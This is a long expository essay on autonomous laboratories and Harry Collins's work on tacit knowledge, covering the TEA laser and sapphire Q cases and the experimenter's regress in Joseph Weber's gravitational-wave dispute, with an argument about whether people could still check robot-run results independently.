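# Tacit Knowledge, the Experimenter's Regress and Autonomous Laboratories

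## Robot-run experiments and the question of checking them by hand

In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software chooses the next ones. Many researchers call this a self-driving laboratory. These laboratories now search for battery materials, screen drugs and engineer proteins, some of them unattended overnight.

Scientists check one another's findings by repeating the experiment, which usually takes practical skill, such as steady hands, a trained eye and a sense of when the apparatus is not working properly. If machines in autonomous laboratories do the bench work, fewer people will have reason to acquire that skill, and it is not obvious who could then check the results.

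### One turn of the loop

According to King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, an autonomous laboratory has a closed feedback loop, in which each result changes what the machines do next. The robots that drug companies and hospital laboratories have used for decades to repeat fixed procedures lack this loop. Ross King's teams built two of the first autonomous systems: Adam, which worked out the functions of yeast genes, and Eve, which searched for drugs.

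The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run together, shows how the loop works. Its purpose is to find and make new inorganic materials. The software starts from a model of what is known so far, based on computer predictions, published recipes and the lab's own past results. It then picks the next experiment, typically one that looks promising or one whose outcome would improve the model most. Finally, it turns that experiment into a protocol, a list of instructions for particular machines.

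Robots then carry out the experiment. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes powders travelling through the A-Lab in small crucibles. Machines mix them into a slurry, spin them with zirconium beads and bake them in industrial ovens. An instrument then scans the product by X-ray diffraction, which reveals a crystal's structure from how it scatters X-rays. In battery work, another instrument measures how well ions move through the material. Software interprets the measurements, updates the model and chooses the next experiment.

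Experimental results are easy to misinterpret. In the Chinese newspaper report *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, Zhang (2026) describes a Google prototype that designs molecules and tests them with a liquid-handling robot. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system mistakenly identified one of its molecules as an improvement. Added controls showed that the molecule did not recognise its target at all, so instead of continuing to learn from a false success, the system changed its design rules and did better in the next round.

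### What exists in late 2026, and what people still do

The A-Lab has run for about three years and, according to Scientific American, completes its cycles roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Its best-known paper, from 2023, was corrected after outside researchers questioned whether its materials were new. Eve is still running at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that Eve's builders have added large language models and automated reasoning, and that the system now studies brewer's yeast with little human intervention. In November, Attwood (2026) described the University of Nottingham's new laboratory for advanced materials in *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery*. Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans for an automated materials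 laboratory in Britain, overseen by a team of researchers.

Companies have built larger automated laboratories. The drug developer Recursion has robots in Salt Lake City that can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, mostly treating cells and photographing them. Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston builds wheeled modules with robotic arms that scientists can rearrange for different experiments, and OpenAI has used Ginkgo's equipment to run protein-making experiments designed by a language model. Ginkgo also runs a cloud laboratory, an automated facility that carries out experiments outside users submit remotely. In December 2025 the US energy secretary opened a $47 million Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

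Robot-run experiments are still a small part of science. According to Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?*, the "overwhelming majority" of experimental work in 2025 was done by hand at the bench. The company sells lab automation, so it has a reason to stress how much hand work remains, but no obvious reason to understate its own industry's reach.

Automated laboratories still need people. King notes that a robot may transfer liquids by itself while a technician loads the plates, opens packages, replaces pipette tips, moves samples and clears faults. When a rack jams or a sample spills in the A-Lab at night, everything stops. A sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the A-Lab's staff had to make a fake finger so that the robots could press the start button on one machine.

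Some engineers want that kind of rescue to become routine. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, staged three common faults: a transfer that halted midway, a missing vial holder and a dropped vial. Volunteers repaired each one by steering a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on the arm's wrist. They tended to finish faster when the controls for tilting the gripper were on separate keys, though the study had few participants. Such repairs still depend on the judgement of a person, who may never touch the glassware.

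People also set limits on robot-run experiments and approve them. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an AI agent chose measurements for a chemical screen, but only within a campaign that a researcher had approved, and it had no direct access to the instrument. It flagged failed sample transfers and identified the best-performing oxidant, and a separate analysis of the data gave the same ranking. Google's prototype likewise relies on scientists to review sequences, check protocols and supervise the robots. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that technicians at Ginkgo noticed when OpenAI's model specified a negative volume of water.

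Engineers also have to program any operation a laboratory cannot already perform, and that job may be the next to shrink. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues describe AI agents that write the robot skills a new experiment needs and test them in simulation before trying them on real equipment. Their system made quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals, in 96 wells through 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

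Autonomy labels can mislead. Wu and colleagues place the A-Lab at the fourth of five levels of autonomy, where design, execution and analysis need little human help. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts it at the top of a different scale and describes its loop as entirely independent of human supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the student's late-night Slack messages. People also set the direction of the A-Lab's research. On King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, that looks more like level 3, where the system runs the loop itself but people fix the question and the range of options beforehand.

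### Replication and independence

A direct replication checks a result by repeating the experiment with the same method, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with a different method. Suppose a psychologist finds that students who are told that certain rats are "maze-bright" record faster times for those rats, although they are no different from the others. A direct replication would give more students the same false information about more rats. A conceptual replication might falsely tell observers that volunteers had drunk caffeine and see whether the observers recorded faster heartbeats. If they did, the effect would probably have little to do with rats or mazes, and the general idea that expectations influence observations would gain support.

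Either kind of replication can mislead if it inherits the original's mistakes. If a thermometer reads two degrees high, a second experiment with the same thermometer will agree with the first, and both will be wrong. Scientists therefore value independent replication, which would probably not repeat the original's errors because it does not share their causes. Independence is a matter of degree, and it depends more on the sources of error than on the people involved. If two rival teams use the same faulty thermometer, their temperature measurements are not independent.

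A robot can repeat exact times, temperatures and settings, which King counts among the main attractions of automated science. But King also warns that a robot can repeat a systematic error "with exceptional precision", and that one software defect could lead several laboratories to reproduce the same false result. A laboratory that reruns its own procedure on its own machine shows that the result is repeatable, but showing that it is reproducible requires different equipment, a different implementation and a different place.

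Robots can do some of this checking themselves. King reports that Eve tested claims from the cancer-biology literature with two experimental teams and different breast-cancer cell lines. The results gave significant evidence that 43 of the claims were repeatable, and evidence that 22 were reproducible or robust. Since robots can replicate some results, the worry about robot-run science is what happens when the original and the check both come from machines, and the people who might have caught a shared mistake no longer know how to do the experiment.

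### Harry Collins

The sociologist Harry Collins, of Cardiff University, began in 1970 to study how scientists learn to do experiments, after visiting laboratories at the University of Essex in search of a master's thesis topic. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he recalls finding that nobody could get a new kind of laser to work from published articles alone. He used the laser study to develop the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, which is knowledge or ability that passes between people by personal contact but that nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, diagrams or formulas. He also recalls finding later that physicists hunting for gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) could not agree on whether their detectors worked. That dispute led him to an idea of his own, the experimenter's regress, in which scientists know a good experiment by its correct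 result but can know the correct result only from a good experiment. During the "science wars" of the 1990s, some scientists and philosophers accused Collins of undermining science by making it look like an ordinary craft. Collins replies that he has always loved science, and that showing how the work is done only means finding better reasons to trust it.

### The argument

Put Collins's findings next to the autonomous laboratory and an uncomfortable argument follows. It has four premises, the last of which follows from the others:

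1. Repeating an experiment takes skill that written reports do not carry.
2. That skill survives only while people practise it.
3. Robots are taking over the practice.
4. So people will lose the ability to replicate robot-run results independently.

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that language models lack laboratory know-how because scientists acquire it by doing and rarely write it down. For the same reason, if people hand research over entirely to AI, the world will sooner or later stop producing human experts, and nobody will be able to question a surprising result instead of treating the machine as an oracle. They call this discussion speculative and think education could prevent the outcome if students still run experiments and reproduce known results by hand, much as schools kept teaching arithmetic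 after the calculator.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. The most direct test of the first is to give competent people a written report and see whether they can make the experiment work without visiting the original laboratory. Examples of what reports leave out are also evidence. Bisht and colleagues mention reagents that behave differently from one supplier to the next, and battery measurements that reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material. Interviews are weaker evidence, since they record what scientists believe about their own skill, but they help to show what the skill consists of. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a field scientist could not get ChatGPT to help with a faulty robot because the scientist could not describe the robot's movement in words. Protocols detailed enough for a machine to execute would be evidence against the premise if they worked in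 a new laboratory with no human help.

The second premise is about time, so it needs historical evidence on how long it took to revive techniques that people had stopped using, and how much the old documents helped. It also needs evidence on how scientists learn. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that apprenticeship teaches scientists what deserves a second look, and that judging whether an instrument is behaving normally cannot be cleanly separated from operating it. If that is right, a person who only reads results may never develop that judgement.

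Observers of working laboratories can supply evidence for the third by recording which tasks have moved to machines, which have stayed with people, and what those people do all day. The Innovative Genomics Institute, for example, isolates gut microbes from cattle with a $1 million automated system that needs one automation engineer and one microbiologist. Reshma Shetty, a founder of Ginkgo, told Michigan Public's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) that she used to rush the design of an experiment to leave time for pipetting, and now spends longer on the design while robots pipette overnight. Scientists who work in automated biology facilities say in *Creativity in the BioFoundry* (2026) that at a bench they would notice a problem as it happened, but with robots they find it afterwards, in the data and logs. Reading logs well may be a new skill, but it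 still draws on bench experience, and it is unclear where the next generation will get that experience. The techniques that robots cannot yet perform matter too, because people will have to keep practising them.

The fourth claim follows from the other three only if an independent check requires people who can do the experiment by hand, and that could be false in several ways. A second robotic laboratory with different machines and software might be independent enough. An outsider might learn a good deal about a laboratory's reliability without repeating its work, by slipping a false signal into an experiment or sending samples whose contents the outsider already knows. Some people may be able to judge an experiment they could not perform. And people might be able to recover a lost skill when they need it badly enough. Physicists, clinical laboratories and historians of technology have tried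 versions of all of these, and the argument depends largely on how well they worked.

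## Tacit knowledge and how it passes between laboratories

The argument about autonomous laboratories begins with the claim that repeating an experiment takes skill that written reports do not convey. The best-known evidence comes from two cases Harry Collins followed closely, one involving lasers and the other sapphire crystals. In both, competent physicists had the published papers but could not make the experiment work until they had dealt directly with people who could.

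### Polanyi's idea and Collins's definition

Polanyi, a chemist before he turned to philosophy, wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." Skills were his clearest examples. People can ride a bicycle with no idea, or a completely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

Polanyi also gave a rule for what cyclists do, which *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of Collins's work, reproduces. A rider who tips to one side must steer into a curve on that side. The radius r of the curve depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

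r ∝ v² / α

To stay upright, a cyclist must steer in a gentler curve the faster they are going and a sharper one the further they have tipped. No one can ride by calculating this, and knowing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for being able to ride.

Polanyi was mainly interested in what an individual knows, and Collins in how abilities spread through a group. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he first described laser builders as people learning a new language, and that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge.

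His definition reflects this interest in how knowledge is passed on. He counts as tacit any ability that scientists teach in person and have not written down, whether or not they could write it down. The category is rather mixed, since it includes both trade secrets and a sense of balance. But it also lets an observer infer when tacit knowledge is involved. If people who have only the papers keep failing, and people who have also visited a successful laboratory succeed, the visits probably supplied something the papers lacked.

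### The TEA laser

Collins's first case was the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure carbon dioxide (TEA) laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories were trying to get more power out of gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. An electric discharge has to energise the gas evenly, but at higher pressures it tends to turn into an arc, like a small bolt of lightning. A Canadian defence laboratory solved the problem with pulses too short for an arc to build up. It also ran the discharge across the laser instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. The first version worked in 1968, and the laboratory kept it secret until early 1970.

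The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest type could build another in a few days. Money and scale therefore do not explain why other laboratories struggled.

For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins tried to find every British laboratory that was building a TEA laser. In the summer of 1971 he located seven, two government laboratories and five university departments, by asking each laboratory for the names of others. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work, but he found no more. He then interviewed members of all seven laboratories in depth, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

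The laser suited Collins's question because it either worked or did not, so nobody had to argue about who had learned to build one. His work on the experimenter's regress concerns disputes in which scientists lack such a clear sign of success.

No one Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Some physicists thought the early articles would have misled a builder. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article shows its authors have done something, but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

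Apart from the Canadian inventors, the laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or staff moves. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved someone working at the other laboratory for a time. Knowing the details was not enough to pass on the skill. Physicists twice tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and they failed both times.

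One reason is that the builders did not fully understand their own machines. A member of the Canadian laboratory discovered that another laboratory's laser worked because of its transformer's inductance, which affects how quickly the current can change. People had thought the inductance insignificant, and he noticed its importance only because of his earlier experience. Another developer had four theories of how the laser worked, all of which contradicted each other. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but gave up when it could not see why the copy did not work.

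Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. For one model, the source laboratory supplied equations for the electrodes' curved shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One laboratory found the shapes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed them roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked perfectly. Collins estimated that the struggling laboratory could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

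The British universities saw themselves as competitors and seldom helped each other. Some physicists would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. This looked open but kept a good deal back, since visitors did not know what to ask. Much of the other sharing depended on personal connections. One link in North America began because a member of one laboratory had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other.

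Secrecy therefore explains some of the failures. It does not explain the transformer, which nobody could have mentioned because nobody knew that it mattered.

Collins did not claim that building the laser from papers was impossible. He admitted that the case was probably unusually favourable to his argument, because the field was too new for the physicists to have learned its skills as students. Interviews at a dozen laboratories cannot show how common the problem is in science. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built the laser first, so their failure as instructions is weak evidence about what a thorough article could do. One later article included scale drawings, photographs, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had begun by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

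### Twenty years of unrepeated measurements

The sapphire case took much longer to resolve. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported since about 1980 that sapphire crystals had extraordinarily high quality factors. The quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly an object stops ringing after something strikes it. It equals 2π times the energy stored in the vibration, divided by the energy lost in each cycle. For an object that vibrates f times a second, the vibration shrinks to half its size in a time

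t = Q ln 2 / (πf)

The Russians measured Qs of up to 400 million at room temperature. At the crystals' typical frequency of 40,000 vibrations a second, a vibration with that Q takes about 37 minutes to fall to half its amplitude. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow could not get above about 50 million, which means less than five minutes.

The difference mattered because physicists wanted better mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors. A mirror with a high Q rings at a very pure tone, so its vibrations are less likely to spread into the frequencies the detector measures.

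*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how the measurement works. The experimenter hangs a sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread or wire, clamps the ends and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing. The experimenter then switches off the field and uses a laser to follow the vibration as it dies away.

The difficulty is losing as little energy as possible outside the crystal. The thread rubs against the crystal, the clamp rubs against the thread, and any air left in the chamber damps the motion. If the thread's natural frequency is close to the crystal's, the thread absorbs energy too. Nearly every mistake therefore shortens the ringing and makes the Q look too low.

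That made the Russian results plausible, but some Western physicists still doubted them. The Cold War had kept the two communities apart, and cheating would have been easy. The Russians had also let people think they might have special crystals developed for military use.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Soon afterwards a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 different ways of hanging it without getting a Q above 20 million. When they told him, he looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said.

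The Glasgow physicists still believed Checkhov because they had watched him correctly predict which changes to the apparatus would improve the result and which would make it worse. In June 1999 he returned with another crystal, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q above 100 million, a first in the West. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on Russian sapphire. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present, but that person had been in the laboratory during Checkhov's visits, so the skill had still passed through personal contact.

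Checkhov's visits changed several things about how the group worked:

- They had been hanging the crystal from steel piano wire. He used fine Chinese silk thread and kept tungsten wire, which could double the Q but was harder to clamp and polish, for the final measurement.
- They had used long suspensions, like those in a full-scale detector. He used very short ones, whose natural frequencies are further apart and so less likely to match the crystal's.
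- They had pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before every run. He took half as long and accepted a poorer vacuum until the last runs, so he could try more arrangements in a day.
- They had tended to accept a Q once several runs agreed. He would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed a result.

The thread also needed grease. One method was to rub a thicker thread with lard, wipe it, and briefly hang the crystal from it. This left a thin ring of fat on the crystal for the fine thread to sit on. The other method was to run the fine thread across the bridge of the nose or behind the ear. Some people's skin was too dry for this, and the Glasgow team began to record in its notebooks whose grease was on which thread.

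Nature's editorial *A little knowledge* (2014) retells the story with skin oil as the missing ingredient, but this is a weak explanation. Checkhov used lard and skin oil interchangeably, and a book by Braginsky and colleagues, available in English since 1985, had already mentioned the importance of a fatty film such as pork fat. The book also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, though a reader could easily have taken it for a rough sketch. Some of the crucial facts were therefore in print, but readers could not tell from the book how much each one mattered or how much grease was enough.

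### Five kinds of knowledge that pass by contact

Collins used the sapphire case to distinguish five kinds of knowledge that visits can pass on.

| Kind | Why a written report does not convey it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps it back, or the journal has no space for it | Laser builders who answered questions but volunteered nothing |
| Mismatched salience | The experimenter does not realise that others need to know it, and they do not know what to ask | The very short suspension |
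| Ostensive | Words and pictures cannot convey it, but pointing, demonstrating or feeling can | How much grease to leave on the thread |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter does something important without realising that it matters, and a visitor copies the habit | The varnish on a Stradivarius violin |
| Uncognised or uncognisable | People do it without knowing how, and perhaps could never find out | Forming a correct sentence in one's native language |

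A real skill can fall into several of these categories at once. Collins puts the greasing under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge, because the Glasgow physicists had to learn that it was important, see what the right amount looked like, and pick up habits that neither side had thought to mention. In one run he watched, the Q came out slightly low, and the experimenter blamed too little grease, judging only by how the band of fat on the crystal had looked.

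Collins found no uncognisable knowledge passing from Moscow to Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of science. This does not show that the measurement could be made without such knowledge, since a visitor who had never worked in a laboratory would have had much more to learn from Checkhov than how to use silk and lard.

### How difficult procedures become routine

Collins gives four ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. People who work together notice what they had been leaving out and tell each other. As science advances, experimenters learn why something works and can write it down, as they could with the transformer once they knew about its inductance. A skill can also spread while still tacit, as more people work beside someone who has it. And engineers can build the skill into equipment that works when switched on.

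Unlike the other three routes, building the skill into equipment gives people the result without the ability. By the early 1970s two Canadian firms had bought rights to versions of the TEA laser, and one British laboratory bought a finished laser after failing to build its own, so it could use the beam without knowing how to make the laser. Autonomous laboratories extend this to whole experiments. Little is lost at first if the other three routes have already spread the skill widely, but if a machine takes over an experiment that only a few people could ever do, there may be hardly anyone left who can do it by hand.

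### Reporting how hard an experiment was

A laboratory that has tried and failed for six months to repeat a result could give up, keep trying, arrange a visit or announce that the result is wrong. The best choice depends partly on how long success should take. Someone who thought people learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles do not work. A physicist made a similar point to Collins, saying "Once you know it will go you can do it" about the helium-neon laser, which takes great patience to line up.

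Collins therefore proposed that papers should include a "second order measure of skill", an idea he had developed earlier with Trevor Pinch and Larry Carbone. Experimenters would record how hard the skill was to acquire and how hard the experiment still is, instead of describing the skill itself. His sample entry describes a team that needed 17 months and about 165 runs, each lasting around a day, to get its first result. The team now usually succeeds with a new sample in about seven runs of two hours each, though it has sometimes needed only one and sometimes 13.

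Reporting how many attempts an experiment took would add a few lines to a paper, and a reader who had failed 20 times would know whether to be worried. It would not tell the reader what to do differently, which the Glasgow group had also needed to know. Collins expected resistance, because scientific papers conventionally make experiments look effortless, and a list of failures can look like weakness. A robotic system could count its runs automatically, but the total would show how hard the experiment was for that system, and a person working by hand might find it much easier or harder.

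Successful replication makes scientists trust a result, but trust can also lead to replication. In the sapphire case, the Glasgow group kept going through a year of failure only because it trusted the Russians. Such persistence is fairly safe when errors almost always push a measurement in one direction. In other experiments, people who keep adjusting the equipment until they see the expected answer may fool themselves.

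### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

Collins later decided that he had been treating different kinds of tacit knowledge as one. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he distinguished three kinds, according to what prevents people from making each explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because of how people happen to deal with each other. For example, someone may keep a secret or not realise what another person needs to be told. In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, the physician Stephen Henry describes a doctor who is running late and does not notice that a patient is annoyed. The doctor could have noticed, or the patient could have said so.

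Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. Riders cannot calculate and react fast enough to use Polanyi's rule, but a machine might, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles. Collins counts this as one way of making the knowledge explicit.

Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. A cyclist in traffic needs balance but also has to understand what other road users expect and will tolerate. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but only someone who belongs to the society that eats the bread can judge how much one loaf may differ from another.

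All three kinds feel the same to the person who has them, and most skills involve more than one. According to Collins, people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but not collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee".

He also says that much of what the TEA laser builders learned from each other was relational. That weakens the claim that reports cannot convey experimental skill. Most of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow group could also be written down, including the weight of the grease and the length of the thread. Collins's own paper contains much of it.

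Henry found something similar when doctors and patients watched and discussed videos of their own appointments. Most of their comments were about things they had not noticed at the time. So reports leave out much that they could include, but their authors often learn what is missing only when someone else gets stuck.

### Could all of it be written down?

Several critics dispute how Collins divides tacit knowledge into kinds, and his claim about collective knowledge has drawn the most direct attack. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that Collins confuses the social with the collective. People learn to understand one another by living together, but it does not follow that they all draw on a single body of knowledge that belongs to the group. Turner thinks that how individuals learn from each other explains everything the collective kind was supposed to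 explain. If he is right, the practical difference for laboratories would be modest. Newcomers would still need contact with people who have the skill, but two people who trained in the same laboratory might come away with somewhat different abilities.

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, doubts that collective knowledge has to stay tacit. If people can pick up the cues that show what is appropriate in a given situation, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. Large language models have since strengthened this objection. They follow many conventions of conversation that nobody wrote out as rules for them, although they learned these conventions from an enormous amount of human writing.

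Taber also objects to the relational kind. If one physicist knows something and does not tell another, he argues, the first has explicit knowledge, the second is merely ignorant, and neither has tacit knowledge. This seems right about the individuals. But Collins is describing how knowledge spreads, and a physicist who needs a visit to find out about short suspensions needs it whatever we call the missing fact. The border between tacit and explicit can also shift with people's interests. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that people use the ambiguity strategically, for example in labour conflicts. The laser builders who answered only the questions their visitors asked did something similar.

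A different objection is that Collins neglects the person who is supposed to have the knowledge. Early builders of the TEA laser copied the short leads at the top of the device without realising that the leads' length affected the inductance and helped the laser to work. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that nobody seems to have known anything about those leads, tacitly or otherwise, and that they were a by-product of copying.

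According to the same critique, it is odd that a person's knowledge of cycling should become less tacit because a robot somewhere can ride a bicycle. The robot shows that the task can be mechanised, but it does not help anyone learn to ride. Similarly, when laboratory robots take over a skill, it may become explicit in Collins's sense while fewer and fewer people have it.

The most sweeping objection is that all tacit knowledge will eventually become explicit. Collins notes that some reductionists expect physics and chemistry to explain every human ability one day. In a more practical version described in Nature, James Revill and Catherine Jefferson argue that communications technology is already making tacit knowledge in the life sciences explicit. One journal requires scientists to film their techniques. A film would have shown the Glasgow group the short suspension and the thread passing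 behind Checkhov's ear, but it might not have shown how much grease was enough or that some people's skin was too dry.

*Making the Tacit Explicit* (2012) describes articulating tacit knowledge as constructing an explanation for a particular audience, to repair a gap in what that audience understands. If so, no account of an experiment could be complete for every reader, because newcomers will lack knowledge that the writer never thought to explain.

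Collins argues that as long as science keeps developing, there will always be some new experiments that nobody yet fully understands, and that some of the skill they require will pass only from person to person until they are understood. His argument holds whether or not some knowledge must stay tacit forever. The period before an experiment is fully understood is also when other scientists most want to check its result. The Glasgow group could eventually read about silk thread and lard, but only because its members had already spent a year finding out about them.

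## The experimenter's regress

A working TEA laser could vaporise concrete, and a higher Q in the sapphire experiments usually meant a better measurement, so physicists could tell when they were improving. Collins also studied a dispute in which physicists had no such guide. In the early 1970s, several groups looked for gravitational waves with similar detectors and got conflicting results, and nobody knew beforehand what a good detector should find.

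Collins saw the experimenter's regress in this dispute because physicists needed to know the correct result to tell which detectors were good. Philosophers have argued about the idea since the 1980s.

### Joseph Weber's bars

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that accelerating masses give off gravitational waves. A wave slightly stretches and squeezes whatever it passes through, but gravity is so weak that even a violent event in space should barely disturb anything on Earth. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect these waves with a large aluminium bar, which a wave of the right frequency should set ringing. He hung the bar by a wire in a vacuum chamber and used a stack of lead and rubber discs to keep out vibrations from the ground. Piezoelectric crystals, which produce a voltage when squeezed or stretched, turned the ringing into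 an electrical signal.

A bar at room temperature always vibrates a little because its atoms are moving, so the signal had peaks whether or not any waves arrived. Weber set a threshold and counted only the peaks above it. He also used two bars a long way apart and looked for peaks in both at the same moment, since a local disturbance would usually shake only one. Some peaks would still coincide by luck. To estimate how many, he compared the two records again after delaying one of them, which left only accidental coincidences. If N is the number of coincidences without the delay and A the number with it, the excess, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit for how far a count strays from its average by chance), is roughly

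z = (N − A) / √A

In 1969 Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves, at a rate of about seven coincident peaks a day. The rate was hard to believe because it was about 1,000 times what physicists expected from general relativity, according to Allan Franklin's *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* (2010). Franklin, of the University of Colorado, became Collins's main opponent over the case.

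Weber also reported that the peaks followed a 24-hour cycle, which seemed to match the times when the bars faced the centre of the galaxy. James Levine, who worked on one attempt to repeat the experiment, recalled that this cycle did the most to persuade him and others to try. The cycle later disappeared. It was also the wrong length. The Earth does not absorb gravitational waves, so the bars should have responded every 12 hours, once with the centre of the galaxy above them and once with it below.

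### Six detectors that found nothing

Six other experiments looked for the waves and found none, but Weber criticised all six, and his own critics criticised five of them, according to Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a summary of Collins's account. The detectors differed from Weber's in their bars, electronics or statistics, and any difference might explain a failure. Even the implausible rate could be explained, for example if the source were unusually close or the waves fell within the narrow band of frequencies that Weber's bars could pick up.

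The critics did more than report that they had found nothing. Franklin describes how they exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. Most of them extracted peaks with a linear program, while Weber preferred a nonlinear one, so they also ran their own data through his kind of program and still found nothing. Weber's analysis, meanwhile, had several faults:

- A programming error, which Weber admitted, had created false coincidences between his two detectors.
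- He reported coincidences between two detectors although their recordings came from times four hours apart.
- Critics suspected him of varying the threshold until the excess looked largest. Levine and Richard Garwin showed with a computer simulation that this could produce a signal from noise, and another physicist, Peter Kafka, showed the same thing with real data.
- Critics doubted that the apparatus could produce coincidences as narrow in time as the ones he claimed.

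The four-hour mistake poses a difficulty for Collins's argument. No gravitational wave could have caused matching signals in recordings made four hours apart, so physicists could tell that Weber's method found signals in noise without first deciding whether any waves were reaching the Earth.

The suspicion about thresholds also has a simple statistical basis. Franklin and Collins reproduce an account by one of Weber's critics, who was not an eyewitness, in which Weber tried a dozen ways of defining a signal and twenty thresholds on the same data. An excess of three standard deviations arises by chance about 0.135% of the time. In 240 independent tries, the probability of getting at least one is

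1 − (1 − 0.00135)²⁴⁰ ≈ 28%

Tries on the same data are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still be far above 0.135%.

Weber denied tuning the threshold. In 1976 his group published data in which the excess persisted as the threshold changed. At the lowest threshold, the excess was 2.1 standard deviations above a background of about 10,000 accidental coincidences, or roughly 210 extra. At another, it was 3.0 above a background of 62, or roughly 24 extra. These calculations assume that coincidences are independent, but Weber's nonlinear program could turn one large pulse into several peaks, so chance could produce larger fluctuations than these calculations allow.

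### How the dispute ended

At first, most physicists who had found nothing were cautious about what it meant. *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981) reports their position that the result might mean either that there were no waves or that they lacked the skill to find them. Garwin was the first to say in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others then became blunter. A member of Garwin's group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting a null result would have "just sunk without trace".

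By about 1975 nearly all physicists had rejected Weber's claim. In 1978 Kafka and Schnupp published the final result from a detector they had made as similar to Weber's as possible, because every other group's had differed in some way. The detector had found nothing with either kind of program. They published the result even though they thought the answer had long been obvious.

Weber defended his results until he died in 2000. Nobody answered his 1976 paper on thresholds, and Franklin suggests that the only way to check it might have been to let another physicist reanalyse the data. Physicists finally detected gravitational waves in 2015 with a different and far more sensitive kind of instrument.

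### Collins's argument

In Collins (1975), in *The Seven Sexes*, the problem begins with experimental skill, which has no direct measure "except getting the right result". Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, developed this into an argument with four steps:

1. Doing an experiment takes skill, and nobody can put all of that skill into words.
2. People judge whether someone has the skill by whether the experiment succeeds.
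3. When scientists disagree about whether a phenomenon exists, they also disagree about what success would be.
4. So they have no test of competence that is independent of the answer they are arguing about.

The TEA laser escapes at the third step, because everyone agreed what a working laser should do.

Collins concluded that something other than experiment must end such disputes. Physicists he interviewed between 1972 and 1975 said they judged each other's work partly by the experimenter's personality, nationality and record of failures, and the size and prestige of their university. One admitted that this had very little to do with science, but could not analyse Weber's experiment as carefully as they would have liked. Collins took this to show that no set of scientific criteria could settle the matter.

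Feiten points out that this does not follow. Scientists might use reputation as a shortcut even when better criteria exist, because checking someone's apparatus and programs takes a long time. The interviews show that some physicists formed opinions before they had good technical reasons for them, but not that nobody could have found such reasons, and the critics later found some.

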